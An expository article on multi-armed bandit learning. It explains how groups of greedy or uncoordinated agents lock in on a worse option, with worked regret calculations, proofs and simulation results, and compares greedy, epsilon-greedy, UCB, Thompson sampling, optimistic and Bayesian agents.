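# How Uncoordinated Learning Agents Get Stuck on a Suboptimal Action

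## Learning by trial, and three ways a group settles on the wrong action

When several agents learn by trial and error which option gives the highest reward, and each decides for itself, the group can do much worse than it could have. All the agents may settle on a mediocre option while a better one goes untried, or they may crowd onto the best option and reduce its reward for one another. Researchers have studied this problem in shoppers who read each other's reviews, radios that share a set of channels, and teams of learning programs. Much of this work starts from the multi-armed bandit, a model of a single learner, and the group failures are hard to understand without it.

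### The multi-armed bandit

The multi-armed bandit model takes its name from "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines that look identical but pay differently on average, and can find out which pays best only by playing them. The model has a set of options, called arms, and a number of rounds. In each round the agent chooses one arm and receives a reward, usually a number between 0 and 1. Each arm's rewards vary at random around a fixed average, its mean reward, which the agent does not know at the start. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the examples of a news site that shows each visitor one headline and counts clicks, a shop that tries out prices, and a doctor who chooses a treatment for one patient after another. Medical trials were the original application.

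The problem is hard because the agent sees only the reward of the arm it chose. The doctor learns how the patient responded to one treatment, but not how the same patient would have responded to another. By contrast, an investor who puts a dollar into one stock each morning can see the prices of all the stocks by evening, and so learns about every arm whatever the choice was. With that much information, picking the arm with the best record so far is a sound policy, as Foster and Rakhlin (2023) point out in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*. The same policy is unsound in the bandit model, because the agent's own choices determine what data it gets.

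Each choice therefore serves two purposes. Exploration means choosing an arm to learn about it, and exploitation means choosing the arm that looks best on the evidence so far. A choice that serves one purpose well often serves the other less well.

### Regret

Theorists score a learner by its regret: the reward it lost, summed over rounds, compared with always making the best choice. If μ* is the mean reward of the best arm and μ(a_t) the mean of the arm chosen in round t, then over T rounds

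R(T) = T·μ* − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)].

Suppose one arm has a mean reward of 0.6 and the other 0.5. An agent that keeps choosing the worse arm loses 0.1 per round on average, so its regret is 100 after 1,000 rounds and 100,000 after a million. This is called linear regret because it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

A good learner does far better, though it cannot bring its total regret to zero, because it has to try the worse arm occasionally to learn that it is worse. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that any rule that does reasonably well on every set of arms must have regret that grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. For arms that give a reward of 1 or 0 with the means above, their formula gives roughly 11 more units of regret for each tenfold increase in rounds, although this is a long-run result and short runs can differ. Linear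 regret, by contrast, grows tenfold when the run is ten times longer.

### Four rules for choosing an arm

The simplest rule, the greedy one, is to always choose the arm with the highest average reward so far. A greedy agent never explores on purpose. Foster and Rakhlin give a small example in which this goes wrong. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its mean reward is 0.75. The agent tries each arm once and is greedy from then on. With probability 1/4, its single try of arm 2 gives 0. Arm 1's average stays at 0.5, so the agent never goes back to arm 2 and loses 0.25 on average in every later round. The overall chance of getting stuck is higher than 1/4, since a few early failures can also bring arm 2's average below 0.5 after a good first try. Averaged over many runs, regret therefore grows linearly with the number of rounds.

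The standard fix is epsilon-greedy. With some small probability ε the agent picks an arm at random, and otherwise it makes the greedy choice. It never stops sampling any arm, so its estimates of the averages eventually become accurate. But with two arms, means of 0.6 and 0.5, and ε fixed at 0.1, the agent picks the worse arm in at least 5% of rounds, which adds at least 5 units of regret per 1,000 rounds. That is much less than the 100 units for an agent stuck on the worse arm, but regret still grows linearly, as the survey *Online Learning* (2018) notes for any constant ε. Shrinking ε over time avoids this. Slivkins shows that if ε falls roughly as one over the cube root of the round number, regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T to the power 2/3. A faster decrease can make regret grow only logarithmically, but the version in *Online Learning* requires a lower bound on the gap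 between the best arm and the next, which an agent without prior knowledge does not have.

Random exploration also ignores how much the agent already knows about each action. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with three arms. It has tried the first two 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with 2 successes. The second and third arms both average 0.4, but the second is almost certainly worse than the first, while the third might well be better. Epsilon-greedy explores both equally often.

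UCB, short for upper confidence bound, directs exploration toward the arms the agent is most uncertain about. It adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, which is large when the agent has rarely tried the arm, and chooses the arm with the highest total. *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2022) gives the common version, in which the bonus in round t for an arm tried n times is √(2 ln t / n).

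Suppose an agent has tried one arm 100 times with an average reward of 0.6, and another 4 times with an average of 0.5. A greedy agent takes the first arm. In round 105, 2 ln 105 is about 9.3, so UCB gives the first arm a bonus of √(9.3/100), or about 0.31, for a total of 0.91. The second arm's bonus is √(9.3/4), or about 1.53, for a total of 2.03, so UCB takes the second arm. (The total can exceed the maximum reward of 1 because the bonus is large when data are scarce. Only the ranking matters.) If the second arm's average stayed at 0.5, UCB would choose it 54 times in a row before returning to the first. If 0.6 and 0.5 are the true means, those 54 choices add 5.4 units of regret. If the second arm's true mean is 0.7, the agent has found an arm that yields an average of 0.1 more in every future round.

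The argument that this keeps regret small starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent draws strays from the true mean. It implies that, with high probability, every arm's true mean lies within one bonus of its average. Suppose UCB picks an arm whose mean is Δ below the best arm's.

1. The chosen arm's total is at least the best arm's total, which in turn is at least the best arm's true mean.
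2. The chosen arm's total is at most its own true mean plus two bonuses.
3. So Δ is at most two bonuses, that is, 2√(2 ln T / n), and rearranging gives n ≤ 8 ln T / Δ².

An arm with gap Δ therefore gets only about 8 ln T / Δ² tries, each adding Δ to the regret, for a total of about 8 ln T / Δ. With a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the total is about 1,100, against 100,000 for an agent stuck on the worse arm. This upper bound is loose, since the Lai and Robbins lower bound is much smaller, but it grows only logarithmically with T. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that simple rules of this kind achieve logarithmic regret at every point in the run, not just in the limit. The agent needs more tries to tell the arms apart when the gap is small, although each mistake then adds less regret.

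Thompson sampling is the oldest of the four rules and was proposed in 1933 for a problem about clinical trials. The agent holds a probability distribution over each arm's mean reward and updates it with every result. In each round it draws one plausible mean per arm and chooses the arm with the highest draw. The chance of choosing an arm therefore equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the best one. In the three-arm example of Russo and colleagues, these chances are about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so the agent almost never tries the second arm, which is clearly worse, but tries the uncertain third arm fairly often. Thompson sampling also achieves logarithmic regret.

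The differences between the rules are clearest when they all use the same evidence. The table uses the two arms from the UCB example. Each reward is 0 or 1, and Thompson sampling starts from the belief that every mean between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

| Rule | Chance of choosing the little-tried arm (0.5 after 4 tries) over the other (0.6 after 100) | Regret in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
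| Greedy | 0 | Linear |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε fixed at 0.1 | 5% | Linear, with a smaller loss per round |
| UCB | 100% | Logarithmic |
| Thompson sampling | About 32% | Logarithmic |

### Several learners at once

These guarantees cover one agent whose arms have fixed means. When many agents share the same arms, much depends on how they relate to one another. "Uncoordinated" here means that each agent makes its own decision, with no agreed roles and possibly no way to communicate. Boursier and Perchet, whose players are mostly radios looking for a free channel, describe two arrangements that this rules out. A single controller could choose for everybody and easily keep two players off the same arm, or the players could hold distinct ranks from the start, so that player 1 aims for the best arm, player 2 for the second best, and so on.

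Agents can share all their information and still be uncoordinated. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models customers on a review platform who arrive one at a time and see every earlier choice and its result. Each customer picks a product for his or her own benefit and has no reason to experiment to help later ones.

The independent learner is at the other extreme. It learns from its own rewards and does not model or communicate with the others. Claus and Boutilier (1998) note in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* that such an agent may not even be aware that other agents exist. The others are part of its environment, which changes as they learn. An action that earned a high reward earlier may earn a low one now because another agent has changed its behavior, so the single-agent guarantees no longer apply automatically.

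Such groups may fail for at least three different reasons, but the failures can look much the same from outside. The agents keep making the same choice and earn less than they could.

- **Lock-in:** the crowded arm is not the best one, and nobody finds out because the agents have stopped trying the better arm.
- **Selection conflict:** the crowded arm is the best one but cannot serve everyone, so agents who choose it in the same round lose some or all of the reward.
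- **Miscoordination:** the best joint action looks bad to each agent while its partners are still choosing at random, so the agents settle on something safer.

One way to tell the three cases apart is to move a single agent by hand. Under lock-in, an agent moved to the better arm earns more on average, and the others would too if they followed. In a selection conflict, moving one agent to an empty arm raises the group's total, but if everyone followed, they would crowd that arm instead. Under miscoordination, an agent that switches alone to its part of the best joint action gains nothing and usually loses, so the old choice looks right.

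## How a group that always picks the best average stops trying the better arm

Lock-in is the easiest of the three failures to study alone, because the agents do not compete for rewards. Banihashem and colleagues model a review platform that offers two products (the arms) to a series of customers (the agents). Each customer chooses once, and the resulting reward of 1 or 0 joins the public record. An arm's mean reward stays the same however many agents choose it. Before the first agent arrives, the record already holds N₀ results for each arm, which represent early reports by journalists, influencers or paid reviewers.

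The agents share everything they know. (In herding models, covered in a later section, agents see one another's choices but not the results.) The group therefore has the same record as a single learner who made all the choices. If every agent takes the arm with the highest average, the group follows the greedy rule, with a different agent choosing each round.

### One result per arm

Suppose the mean rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, and the record starts with one result for each arm. The better arm's result is 0 with probability 0.4, and the worse arm's result is 1 with probability 0.5. The results are independent, so both happen with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

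In that case the better arm's average starts at 0 and the worse arm's at 1, so the first agent chooses the worse arm. The worse arm's average may fall later, but it can never reach 0, because the first success still counts. Nine failures in a row would leave it at 0.1. An arm's average changes only when an agent chooses that arm, so the better arm's average stays at 0 and no agent ever tries that arm again.

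The group then loses an average of 0.1 per round forever. These runs alone make expected regret after T rounds at least 0.2 × 0.1 × T = 0.02T, which is 20 after 1,000 rounds and 20,000 after a million. For the same gap, UCB's guarantee was a regret of at most about 1,100 after a million rounds.

Each agent chooses sensibly. Agent 500 sees roughly 250 successes in 500 tries of one arm and a single failure of the other. Trying the other arm would give useful information only to later agents. By this point, the estimate of the worse arm is quite accurate. The group's mistake is about the better arm, which nobody samples, so no new result can correct it. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, call an arm like the worse one a decoy, because what the agents observe on it fits another possible world in which it is the best arm.

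A larger gap between the two means makes the unlucky start less likely. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) considers two means that are equally far from 0.5 and differ by Δ. The lucky start, a 1 for the better arm and a 0 for the worse, has probability (1 + Δ)²/4. By the same reasoning, the unlucky start has probability (1 − Δ)²/4, which is about 0.20 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.06 for a gap of 0.5. It reaches zero only at a gap of 1, where the rewards have no randomness.

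### Why the group always settles on one arm

The figure of 0.2 leaves out some ways of getting stuck. To count the others, we can use the fact that a greedy group always eventually settles on one arm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) proves this for two arms by contradiction. If the group switched back and forth forever, both arms would collect infinitely many results, and their averages would converge to the true means. From some round on, the better arm would always have the higher average, so the group would stop switching.

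In *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) prove the same for any number of arms and also work out which arm the group settles on. Suppose each arm has a list, written in advance, of all the rewards it will ever give, and the n-th agent to choose the arm receives the n-th reward. Leaving ties aside, the group settles on the arm whose running average has the highest minimum. Agents leave an arm only when its average drops below another's, so if they keep choosing any other arm, its average eventually falls below that highest minimum and they never return to it.

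A running average swings widely only while it is based on few rewards, so its lowest point usually comes early. An arm's first few rewards can therefore matter more than its true mean. The results for the four possible starts, with means of 0.6 and 0.5, are as follows.

| First result, better arm | First result, worse arm | Probability | Outcome | Adds to the chance of lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
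| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | The group stays on the better arm | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | The group stays on the worse arm | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Agents choose at random until one arm gives a 1, then stay on it | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | Later results decide | At most 0.13 |

In the third row, the probability that the worse arm gives the first success is 0.5/(0.6 + 0.5), or 5/11. In the fourth row, the worse arm's average is certain to fall below 0.5 at some point because 0.5 is its true mean. In 5/9 of the runs that start with a success, the better arm's average never falls below 0.5, and the group settles on the better arm. The total chance of lock-in is therefore between 0.29 and 0.42.

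### More initial results

A single review per product is an extreme case, and one might naively expect the problem to vanish with a reasonable amount of data. With ten initial results per arm, the probability that the better arm starts with ten zeros is only 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001.

But the group can get stuck with much less bad luck, because the better arm's early average only has to fall to a level that the worse arm's average always stays above. If that level is 0.4, the better arm gives four or fewer successes in its first ten results with probability 0.166, and the worse arm's average stays above 0.4 from its tenth result onward with probability at least 0.46. (The second figure comes from a gambler's-ruin calculation, which treats the arm's successes, minus 0.4 for each try, as the money of a gambler who wins on average and may never go broke.) The product is 0.077, more than 700 times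 the naive figure, and counting other levels raises the probability of getting stuck further.

The next table gives approximate chances that no agent ever tries the better arm after the initial results, based on a normal approximation for means close to 0.5.

| Initial results per arm | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | Below one in a billion | 0.11 |
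| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.006 |

The chance depends on N₀Δ², so a gap ten times smaller needs a hundred times as much data for the same protection.

Banihashem and colleagues proved the general version. When the gap Δ is smaller than about 1/√N₀, the chance that greedy agents never choose the better arm is at least of order 1/√N₀. For larger gaps, the bound also includes a factor that shrinks exponentially in N₀Δ². Earlier general arguments relied on the case where every initial result from the better arm is zero, and the probability of that falls exponentially with N₀. An exercise in Slivkins's textbook contains an earlier version of the result, with a bound of order Δ.

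This result is a lower bound, and it understates the risk when the gap is small. Under the normal approximation, the true chance is near 1/4 when the gap is tiny, however large N₀ is. The 1/√N₀ appears because the proof requires the worse arm's average to stay high from its first result, although agents only see averages of at least N₀ results. However, choosing the worse arm loses little reward when the gap is tiny.

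Enough initial data does protect a group of a given size. Banihashem and colleagues note that the N₀ initial results per arm identify the better arm with high probability once the gap exceeds roughly √(log T/N₀). For a gap of 0.1 and a million agents, that is about 1,400 results per arm, ignoring the constant. Collecting them includes trying the worse arm 1,400 times, and in this model whoever wrote the early reports does that exploring. For any fixed N₀, the chance of lock-in stays above zero, so regret still grows linearly as the number of agents increases.

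### Agents who allow for uncertainty

People consider more than averages when they choose. Some discount a product with few reviews, and others are curious about it. Banihashem and colleagues model a wide range of such behavior with one parameter, η. For an arm with n results, an agent may use any value between 0 and 1 that is within √(η/n) of the arm's average result. The agent chooses the arm with the highest value.

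The greedy agent is the case η = 0. With a larger η, an agent may always use the top of the interval (an optimist) or the bottom (a pessimist). Agents may also weight recent results more heavily, favor one brand or pick a value at random, and different agents may behave differently. The interval contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2η), so an η of about 1.84 gives a 95% confidence interval. The version of UCB in the previous section is an optimist with η = 2 ln t, which passes 1.84 in the third round and reaches about 28 after a million rounds. The theorem applies to agents whose η stays fixed as the group grows.

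For such agents, the probability that nobody ever chooses the better arm is at least of order

√((1 + η)/N₀) · e^(−C(η + N₀Δ²)),

where C is a constant that depends on how close the mean rewards are to 0 or 1. When the gap is small, this falls roughly as e^(−Cη). Regret is at least Δ times this probability times T, so it grows linearly for every fixed η. The theorem needs enough initial data to keep the intervals from covering the whole range from 0 to 1.

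The proof looks for two pieces of bad luck that together trap the group.

1. Choose two levels, q₁ and q₂, both a little below the worse arm's true mean. Let q₂ be higher than q₁ by more than 2√(η/N₀).
2. The first piece of bad luck is that the better arm's average over the initial results is at most q₁. This shortfall is of order Δ + √((1 + η)/N₀). The chance of such a shortfall is at least of order e^(−C(η + N₀Δ²)).
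3. The second is that the worse arm's average never falls below q₂, however many agents choose it. Since q₂ lies below the arm's true mean, this has a positive probability even over an infinite run. The probability is at least proportional to the distance between the two, which gives the factor √((1 + η)/N₀).
4. The first event depends only on the better arm's rewards and the second only on the worse arm's. They are independent, so their probabilities multiply.
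5. Suppose both events happen and some agent nevertheless chooses the better arm. Consider the first agent to do so. The better arm still has only its N₀ initial results, so this agent values it at no more than q₁ + √(η/N₀). The agent values the worse arm at no less than q₂ − √(η/N₀), which is more. The agent would therefore have chosen the worse arm, a contradiction.

The third step is unusual because the average must stay above q₂ at all times, while a standard bound would show only that it is probably close to the mean at any one time. Banihashem and colleagues get this from Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that a player's fortune in a fair game ever rises above a given multiple of the starting sum. They construct a quantity that behaves like such a fortune and grows when the arm's average falls.

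Pessimism does not help agents avoid lock-in. If all agents are pessimists, the lower bound on the probability of lock-in is the same as for greedy agents, with no e^(−Cη) factor, even if their degrees of pessimism differ. Intuitively, a pessimist marks down the little-tried arm more than the popular one. Optimistic agents are less prone to lock-in, and the next section explains why the exponential dependence on η is correct for them.

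The theorem shows how regret grows but gives little idea of how often lock-in happens. Banihashem and colleagues have a second version for groups with little initial data, which allows a limited number of agents to choose the better arm before the group abandons it. For means of 0.6 and 0.5 and η = 1, the expression in that version is below 10^(−300), so it gives no practical reason to worry. Realistic rates have to come from simulations.

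### Simulations

Banihashem and colleagues simulated two arms with means of 0.55 and 0.45, and then two with means of 0.51 and 0.49. All agents in a group had the same fixed η, and the groups ranged from pessimistic through greedy to optimistic. They ran each setting 1,000 times, for 1,000 rounds each time. For every round t, they plotted the share of runs in which all agents from t to the end chose the worse arm.

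Failures were significant for both gaps and became more frequent as η decreased, with pessimists counted as having negative η. Optimists with larger η failed less often, so those runs were extended to 10,000 rounds to make the failures easier to see. Failure rates hardly changed under a looser definition of failure that allowed a few choices of the better arm. A streak that lasts until round 1,000 could still end later, so these curves do not measure permanent lock-in directly. For greedy agents, though, the proofs above show that permanent lock-in occurs.

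Zhou and colleagues measured the regret of greedy choice. They drew 100 pairs of arms with means chosen at random between 0.01 and 0.99 and ran each rule 5,000 times on every pair, starting each run with one try of each arm. They studied a single learner, but a group with a shared record would behave the same way.

| Rounds | Greedy regret, 2 arms | Thompson sampling regret, 2 arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
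| 1,200 | 42.5 | 6.04 |
| 2,000 | 70.4 | 6.96 |
| 3,200 | 112 | 7.92 |

The greedy rule's regret grows linearly, by about 14 every 400 rounds, while Thompson sampling's barely grows. By 3,200 rounds, the greedy rule's regret is 14 times as large. These figures are averages over easy and hard pairs of arms, and they include runs in which the greedy rule found the better arm and lost almost nothing. Most of its regret comes from the minority of runs that got stuck.

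With five arms, the pattern is the same but regret is higher. Greedy regret is 132 after 3,000 rounds and 347 after 8,000, compared with 24.1 and 30.1 for Thompson sampling.

### Agents who start with beliefs

The results so far assume that agents look only at the record. Agents may also have prior beliefs, which could keep a careful Bayesian from rejecting a product after one bad review. Banihashem and colleagues prove a separate theorem for this case.

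Each arm's mean reward now comes from a probability distribution, the prior, which all agents know. Every agent updates the prior on the full record and takes the arm with the higher expected mean. The agents need no initial results, because the prior can already include them. If arm 1's expected mean under the prior exceeds arm 2's by G, then with probability at least G, no agent ever tries arm 2.

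The proof follows one number, Z, which is arm 1's expected lead over arm 2 given the record so far.

1. Z starts at G. An agent takes arm 2 only when Z is zero or negative.
2. Z is a martingale, which means that its expected value after the next result equals its value now. A Bayesian who expected the estimate to rise tomorrow would already have raised it today.
3. Stop each run when somebody first chooses arm 2, or at the end if nobody does. A standard theorem about martingales, the optional stopping theorem, implies that the average of Z at the stopping point is still G.
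4. In the runs that stopped because somebody chose arm 2, Z is at most zero. The other runs must therefore make up the whole average of G.
5. Z can never exceed 1, since rewards lie between 0 and 1. So the runs in which nobody tries arm 2 must have a total probability of at least G.

The argument works for any prior, including one in which the two means are correlated, and it has no hidden constants.

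For example, suppose agents initially consider every mean between 0 and 1 equally likely for both arms, and arm 1 then gets one success while arm 2 has no results. The expected means are now 2/3 and 1/2, so G is 1/6. By the theorem, the probability that nobody ever tries arm 2 is at least 1/6.

The exact chance can be worked out here. After s further successes and f failures, arm 1's expected mean is (2 + s)/(3 + s + f). This falls to 1/2 when failures first outnumber successes by one, and at that point an agent tries arm 2 (if ties go to arm 2). If arm 1's true mean is p, and p is above 1/2, the chance that this never happens is (2p − 1)/p. If p is 1/2 or lower, it is certain to happen eventually. Averaging over the possible values of p gives exactly 1/2, three times the guaranteed figure. The theorem is loose because it allows Z to be as large as 1 in the runs that never try arm 2, whereas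 its long-run average in those runs is 1/3. (Half of the runs times 1/3 gives 1/6, as the martingale argument requires.)

In most of these runs the agents lose nothing by ignoring arm 2, because arm 1 really is good, so the theorem alone does not prove a failure. But arm 2's mean is independent of everything the agents see, and in 1/12 of all runs arm 2 is the better arm and nobody ever tries it. Averaged over all runs, this loses 1/96 of a unit of reward per round, or more than 10,000 units over a million agents.

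Slivkins gives a general version for independent priors in *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024). Greedy Bayesian agents have linear regret if each arm's prior has positive density at every mean between 0 and 1. The proof combines three events: arm 1's mean is not close to 1, arm 2's mean is very close to 1, and nobody ever tries arm 2. The second event is independent of the other two, so all three happen together with positive probability, and the group then loses a fixed amount per round. The proof guarantees only a small loss, about 0.00004 per round in the example above, which is roughly 275 times smaller than the 1/96 from the direct calculation.

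These Bayesian results assume that the agents' prior is correct. If it is not, the earlier theorem applies. Banihashem and colleagues show that agents whose beliefs are independent Beta distributions stay within the confidence intervals of the previous model, for an η that depends on how strong the beliefs are compared with the initial data. The lower bound on lock-in therefore still applies, even if the beliefs are entirely unrelated to the true means.

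### More than two arms

Adding arms can make lock-in much more or much less likely, depending on which arms are added. Suppose again that the group starts with one result per arm, and that one arm has a mean of 0.6 and nine have a mean of 0.5. The group abandons the best arm immediately if that arm's first result is 0 and at least one of the other nine results is 1. The probability of this is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁹), or about 0.4, twice the figure for two arms. If instead nine arms have a mean of 0.6 and one has a mean of 0.5, the group settles on the bad arm immediately only if all nine good arms give 0 and the bad arm gives 1, which has a probability of about 0.0001.

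Banihashem and colleagues prove a general lower bound with the same two effects. With the arms ranked by mean reward, and for any two positions m and n with m above n, they bound the probability that no agent ever chooses any of the top m arms. The bound increases in proportion to n − m, the number of somewhat worse arms the group could settle on, since one is enough. It decreases exponentially in m, since all m top arms have to start badly. It never exceeds 1/2. When the bound applies, regret is at least T times this probability times the gap between the best arm and the best arm outside the top m.

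For Bayesian agents, the martingale argument also extends to many arms. For any arm a and any set S of other arms, the chance that no agent ever tries an arm in S is at least the prior mean of a minus the expected value of the highest mean in S. Banihashem and colleagues state a stronger theorem, with the best of all the arms outside S in place of a, but that version is false. Suppose S contains one arm with a known mean of 0.6, and there are two other arms whose means are each 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently. The better of these two has an expected mean of 0.75, so the printed formula would give a chance of at least 0.15 that nobody ever chooses the 0.6 arm. But the first agent chooses it, because each of the other arms has an expected mean of only 0.5.

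The corollary about linear regret still holds after this correction, because its proof requires only that one arm has a lower prior mean than another and that the prior is spread out enough that the neglected arm could be the best.

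## Which agents and which problems escape lock-in

Lock-in lasts because agents stop trying the better arm after poor early results. A group can escape if agents have some reason to try that arm again, or if results from other arms can correct their low estimate of it.

### Optimism

An optimistic agent adds a bonus of √(η/n) to the average of an arm with n results, where η is the same for every agent. As agents keep choosing the worse arm, its bonus shrinks and its value settles near its true mean, while the bonus of the neglected better arm stays the same. The group therefore abandons the better arm only if that arm's average falls so far below the worse arm's true mean that the bonus cannot make up the difference.

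With means of 0.6 and 0.5 again and η = 1, the better arm has a bonus of 0.25 after 16 results. If agents value the worse arm at about 0.5, they drop the better arm only if its average is below 0.25, which means at most three successes. The probability of that is about 0.0009, compared with 0.14 for greedy agents, who drop the arm after seven or fewer successes.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an average of n results falls short of the true mean by √(η/n) is at most e^(−2η) for any n. Increasing η by one cuts this bound by a factor of about seven. The shortfall could happen at any n, but the total risk grows very little once n is well above 1/Δ². Agents abandon the better arm only if its average falls short by the gap Δ plus the bonus, which is very unlikely by then.

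Banihashem and colleagues turn this reasoning into an upper bound for groups in which every agent is an optimist. Up to constant factors, regret is at most

T · Δ(1 + log(1/Δ)) · e^(−cη) + η/Δ,

where c is a constant. The first term covers the runs in which the group gets stuck. The second is the price of checking in all the other runs, where optimists choose the worse arm at most 64η/Δ² times. By then its bonus is only Δ/8, too small to hide the gap.

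For any fixed η, the first term grows in proportion to T. A sharper proof could not remove it, because the lower bound on lock-in from the previous section also falls exponentially in η. The term stops growing only if η grows with log T, so that e^(−cη) shrinks as fast as T grows. As a rough illustration, if the chance of getting stuck is e^(−2η) and the other constants are ignored, a group with a gap of 0.1 and η = 2 loses about 2 units over 1,000 agents but about 1,800 over a million. Keeping T · e^(−2η) at 1 would require an η of about 3.5 for the smaller group and 6.9 for the larger one.

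UCB makes this adjustment automatically because its η is 2 ln t, so a neglected arm's bonus keeps rising until the algorithm selects that arm again. A population of customers does not, because people do not become more optimistic when more customers arrive after them.

If the number of rounds is limited, though, a fixed amount of optimism may be enough. Zhou and colleagues study a greedy rule that adds α imaginary successes to each arm's record, so an arm's score is (successes + α) / tries. (Their general version adds imaginary tries too.) For two arms, their formulas give a lock-in probability of roughly ½ · e^(−2αΔ/(p(1−p))), where p is the better arm's mean, and regret from the extra checking of no more than about α. For means of 0.6 and 0.5, this gives the following approximate upper limits on regret.

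| Imaginary successes per arm | Chance of lock-in | Regret after 1,000 rounds | Regret after a million rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.008 | 6 | 780 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 10 | 22 |
| 15 | 0.000002 | 15 | 15 |

Of the choices in the table, five imaginary successes is the best for a short run and by far the worst for a long one. Regret grows linearly for every fixed α, but with α = 15 the slope is too small to matter within a million rounds. If the designer knows the horizon and chooses α to suit it, the regret bound grows only logarithmically with the horizon. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, rules tuned this way matched or beat Thompson sampling.

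Agents that explore for a fixed period and then choose greedily can still have linear regret, as can agents that start with a fixed stock of results. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that for any fixed-length exploration schedule set in advance, there is a problem with rewards of 0 and 1 on which regret is linear.

### A few optimists are enough

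Agents in this model share one record, so everyone learns from an optimist's experiment. Banihashem and colleagues use this to show that most agents need not be optimists. In their theorem, each agent is independently an optimist with probability q, and the rest may behave in any way consistent with the confidence intervals, including pessimistically.

Let m be slightly more than 64η/Δ². Except in the unlikely runs covered by the first term of the bound, optimists choose the worse arm fewer than m times in total. So once 2m optimists have arrived, at least m of them have chosen the better arm. That arm then has enough samples for a narrow confidence interval, and even a pessimist values it at least half the gap above the worse arm's true mean. After that, agents of all kinds choose the worse arm at most about m more times.

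It takes about 2m/q arrivals to collect 2m optimists, and in the meantime everyone else may be choosing the worse arm and losing Δ each time. The second term of the regret bound therefore becomes η/(qΔ) instead of η/Δ. With a gap of 0.1 and η = 7, and ignoring constants, this term is 70 when every agent is an optimist and 7,000 when one in a hundred is. A group that never learns loses 0.1 per agent, so the optimists help only after about 70,000 agents, of whom some 700 are optimists. A smaller group with the same mix may gain nothing from them.

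The first term does not change, so regret still grows linearly, with a small slope, if the optimists have a fixed η. Regret grows only logarithmically if a fixed share of agents have an η that grows with log T.

Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, found an even stronger effect with two learning programs. In each round, both programs choose an arm and add the result to a shared record. A greedy program has linear regret when it learns alone. When it shares data with UCB, or with an epsilon-greedy program whose ε shrinks at a suitable rate, its regret stays below a constant however long the run is. The Lai and Robbins lower bound implies that no program learning alone can achieve this on every problem.

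The greedy program escapes lock-in because its partner keeps sampling the best arm. If the record holds at least (4/Δ²) ln t results for that arm by round t, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that its average is more than Δ/2 too low is at most 1/t². These chances have a finite sum over all rounds. The greedy program may also overrate a worse arm, but that error corrects itself because each choice of the arm adds a result.

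The partner's regret still grows at least logarithmically, so the partner bears all the loss from exploring. This matters when a company compares two recommendation programs by giving each half of the users but training both on all the data. In such a test the greedy program looks better, although it would do far worse if it served all the users. A later section discusses who would volunteer to explore on these terms.

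### Pessimism

Pessimists fare no better than greedy agents because they subtract √(η/n) from the average of an arm with n results, which penalizes the arms with the fewest results most. Suppose the better arm has three successes in four tries, an average of 0.75, and the worse arm has an average of 0.5 after 100 tries. With η = 1, the pessimist values the better arm at 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 and the worse arm at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. A greedy agent would choose the better arm, but the pessimist chooses the worse one, which already has far more results.

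Pessimism thus adds a new way to neglect the better arm and does not remove the old one. (The proof assumes that the initial data are plentiful compared with the strongest pessimism in the group.)

A bias may favor the better arm by chance. Banihashem and colleagues mention agents who are optimistic about the better arm and pessimistic about the worse one. With fewer than η initial results per arm, these agents value the worse arm at zero and always choose the better arm. Agents equally biased toward the worse arm would always choose that one.

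### Agents who choose several times

The agents considered so far each choose once, so an experiment can only help someone else. People who try several prompts on an AI system, or shop repeatedly at the same marketplace, can use what they learn early on. One might hope that these many small experiments would add up to enough exploration for the whole group.

In some problems, uncoordinated agents escape lock-in. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) gives an example with two arms that each pay a fixed but unknown amount. Each agent chooses twice and keeps the larger reward, so the first agent loses nothing by trying both arms, and afterwards everybody knows which is better.

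The result changes when rewards are random. In the main model of Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, there are two arms with rewards of 0 or 1, and each agent makes m choices in a row before the next agent arrives. All agents start with the same independent Beta beliefs about the two means, and the means are in fact drawn from those distributions. Each agent sees the full history and plans its m choices to maximize its own expected benefit. That benefit may be the sum of its rewards, the best one, the worst one, or any other score that does not depend on the order of the rewards and never falls when a reward rises. Each choice carries a small penalty, and an agent may skip a round.

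Under these assumptions, lock-in has positive probability for every fixed m and every such pair of beliefs in which one arm starts with the higher expected mean. When it occurs, the arm that agents initially expect to be worse is better by a fixed margin, but the group tries it only a limited number of times. Bayesian regret (regret averaged over the possible means) therefore grows linearly with the number of agents if the cost per choice is small enough.

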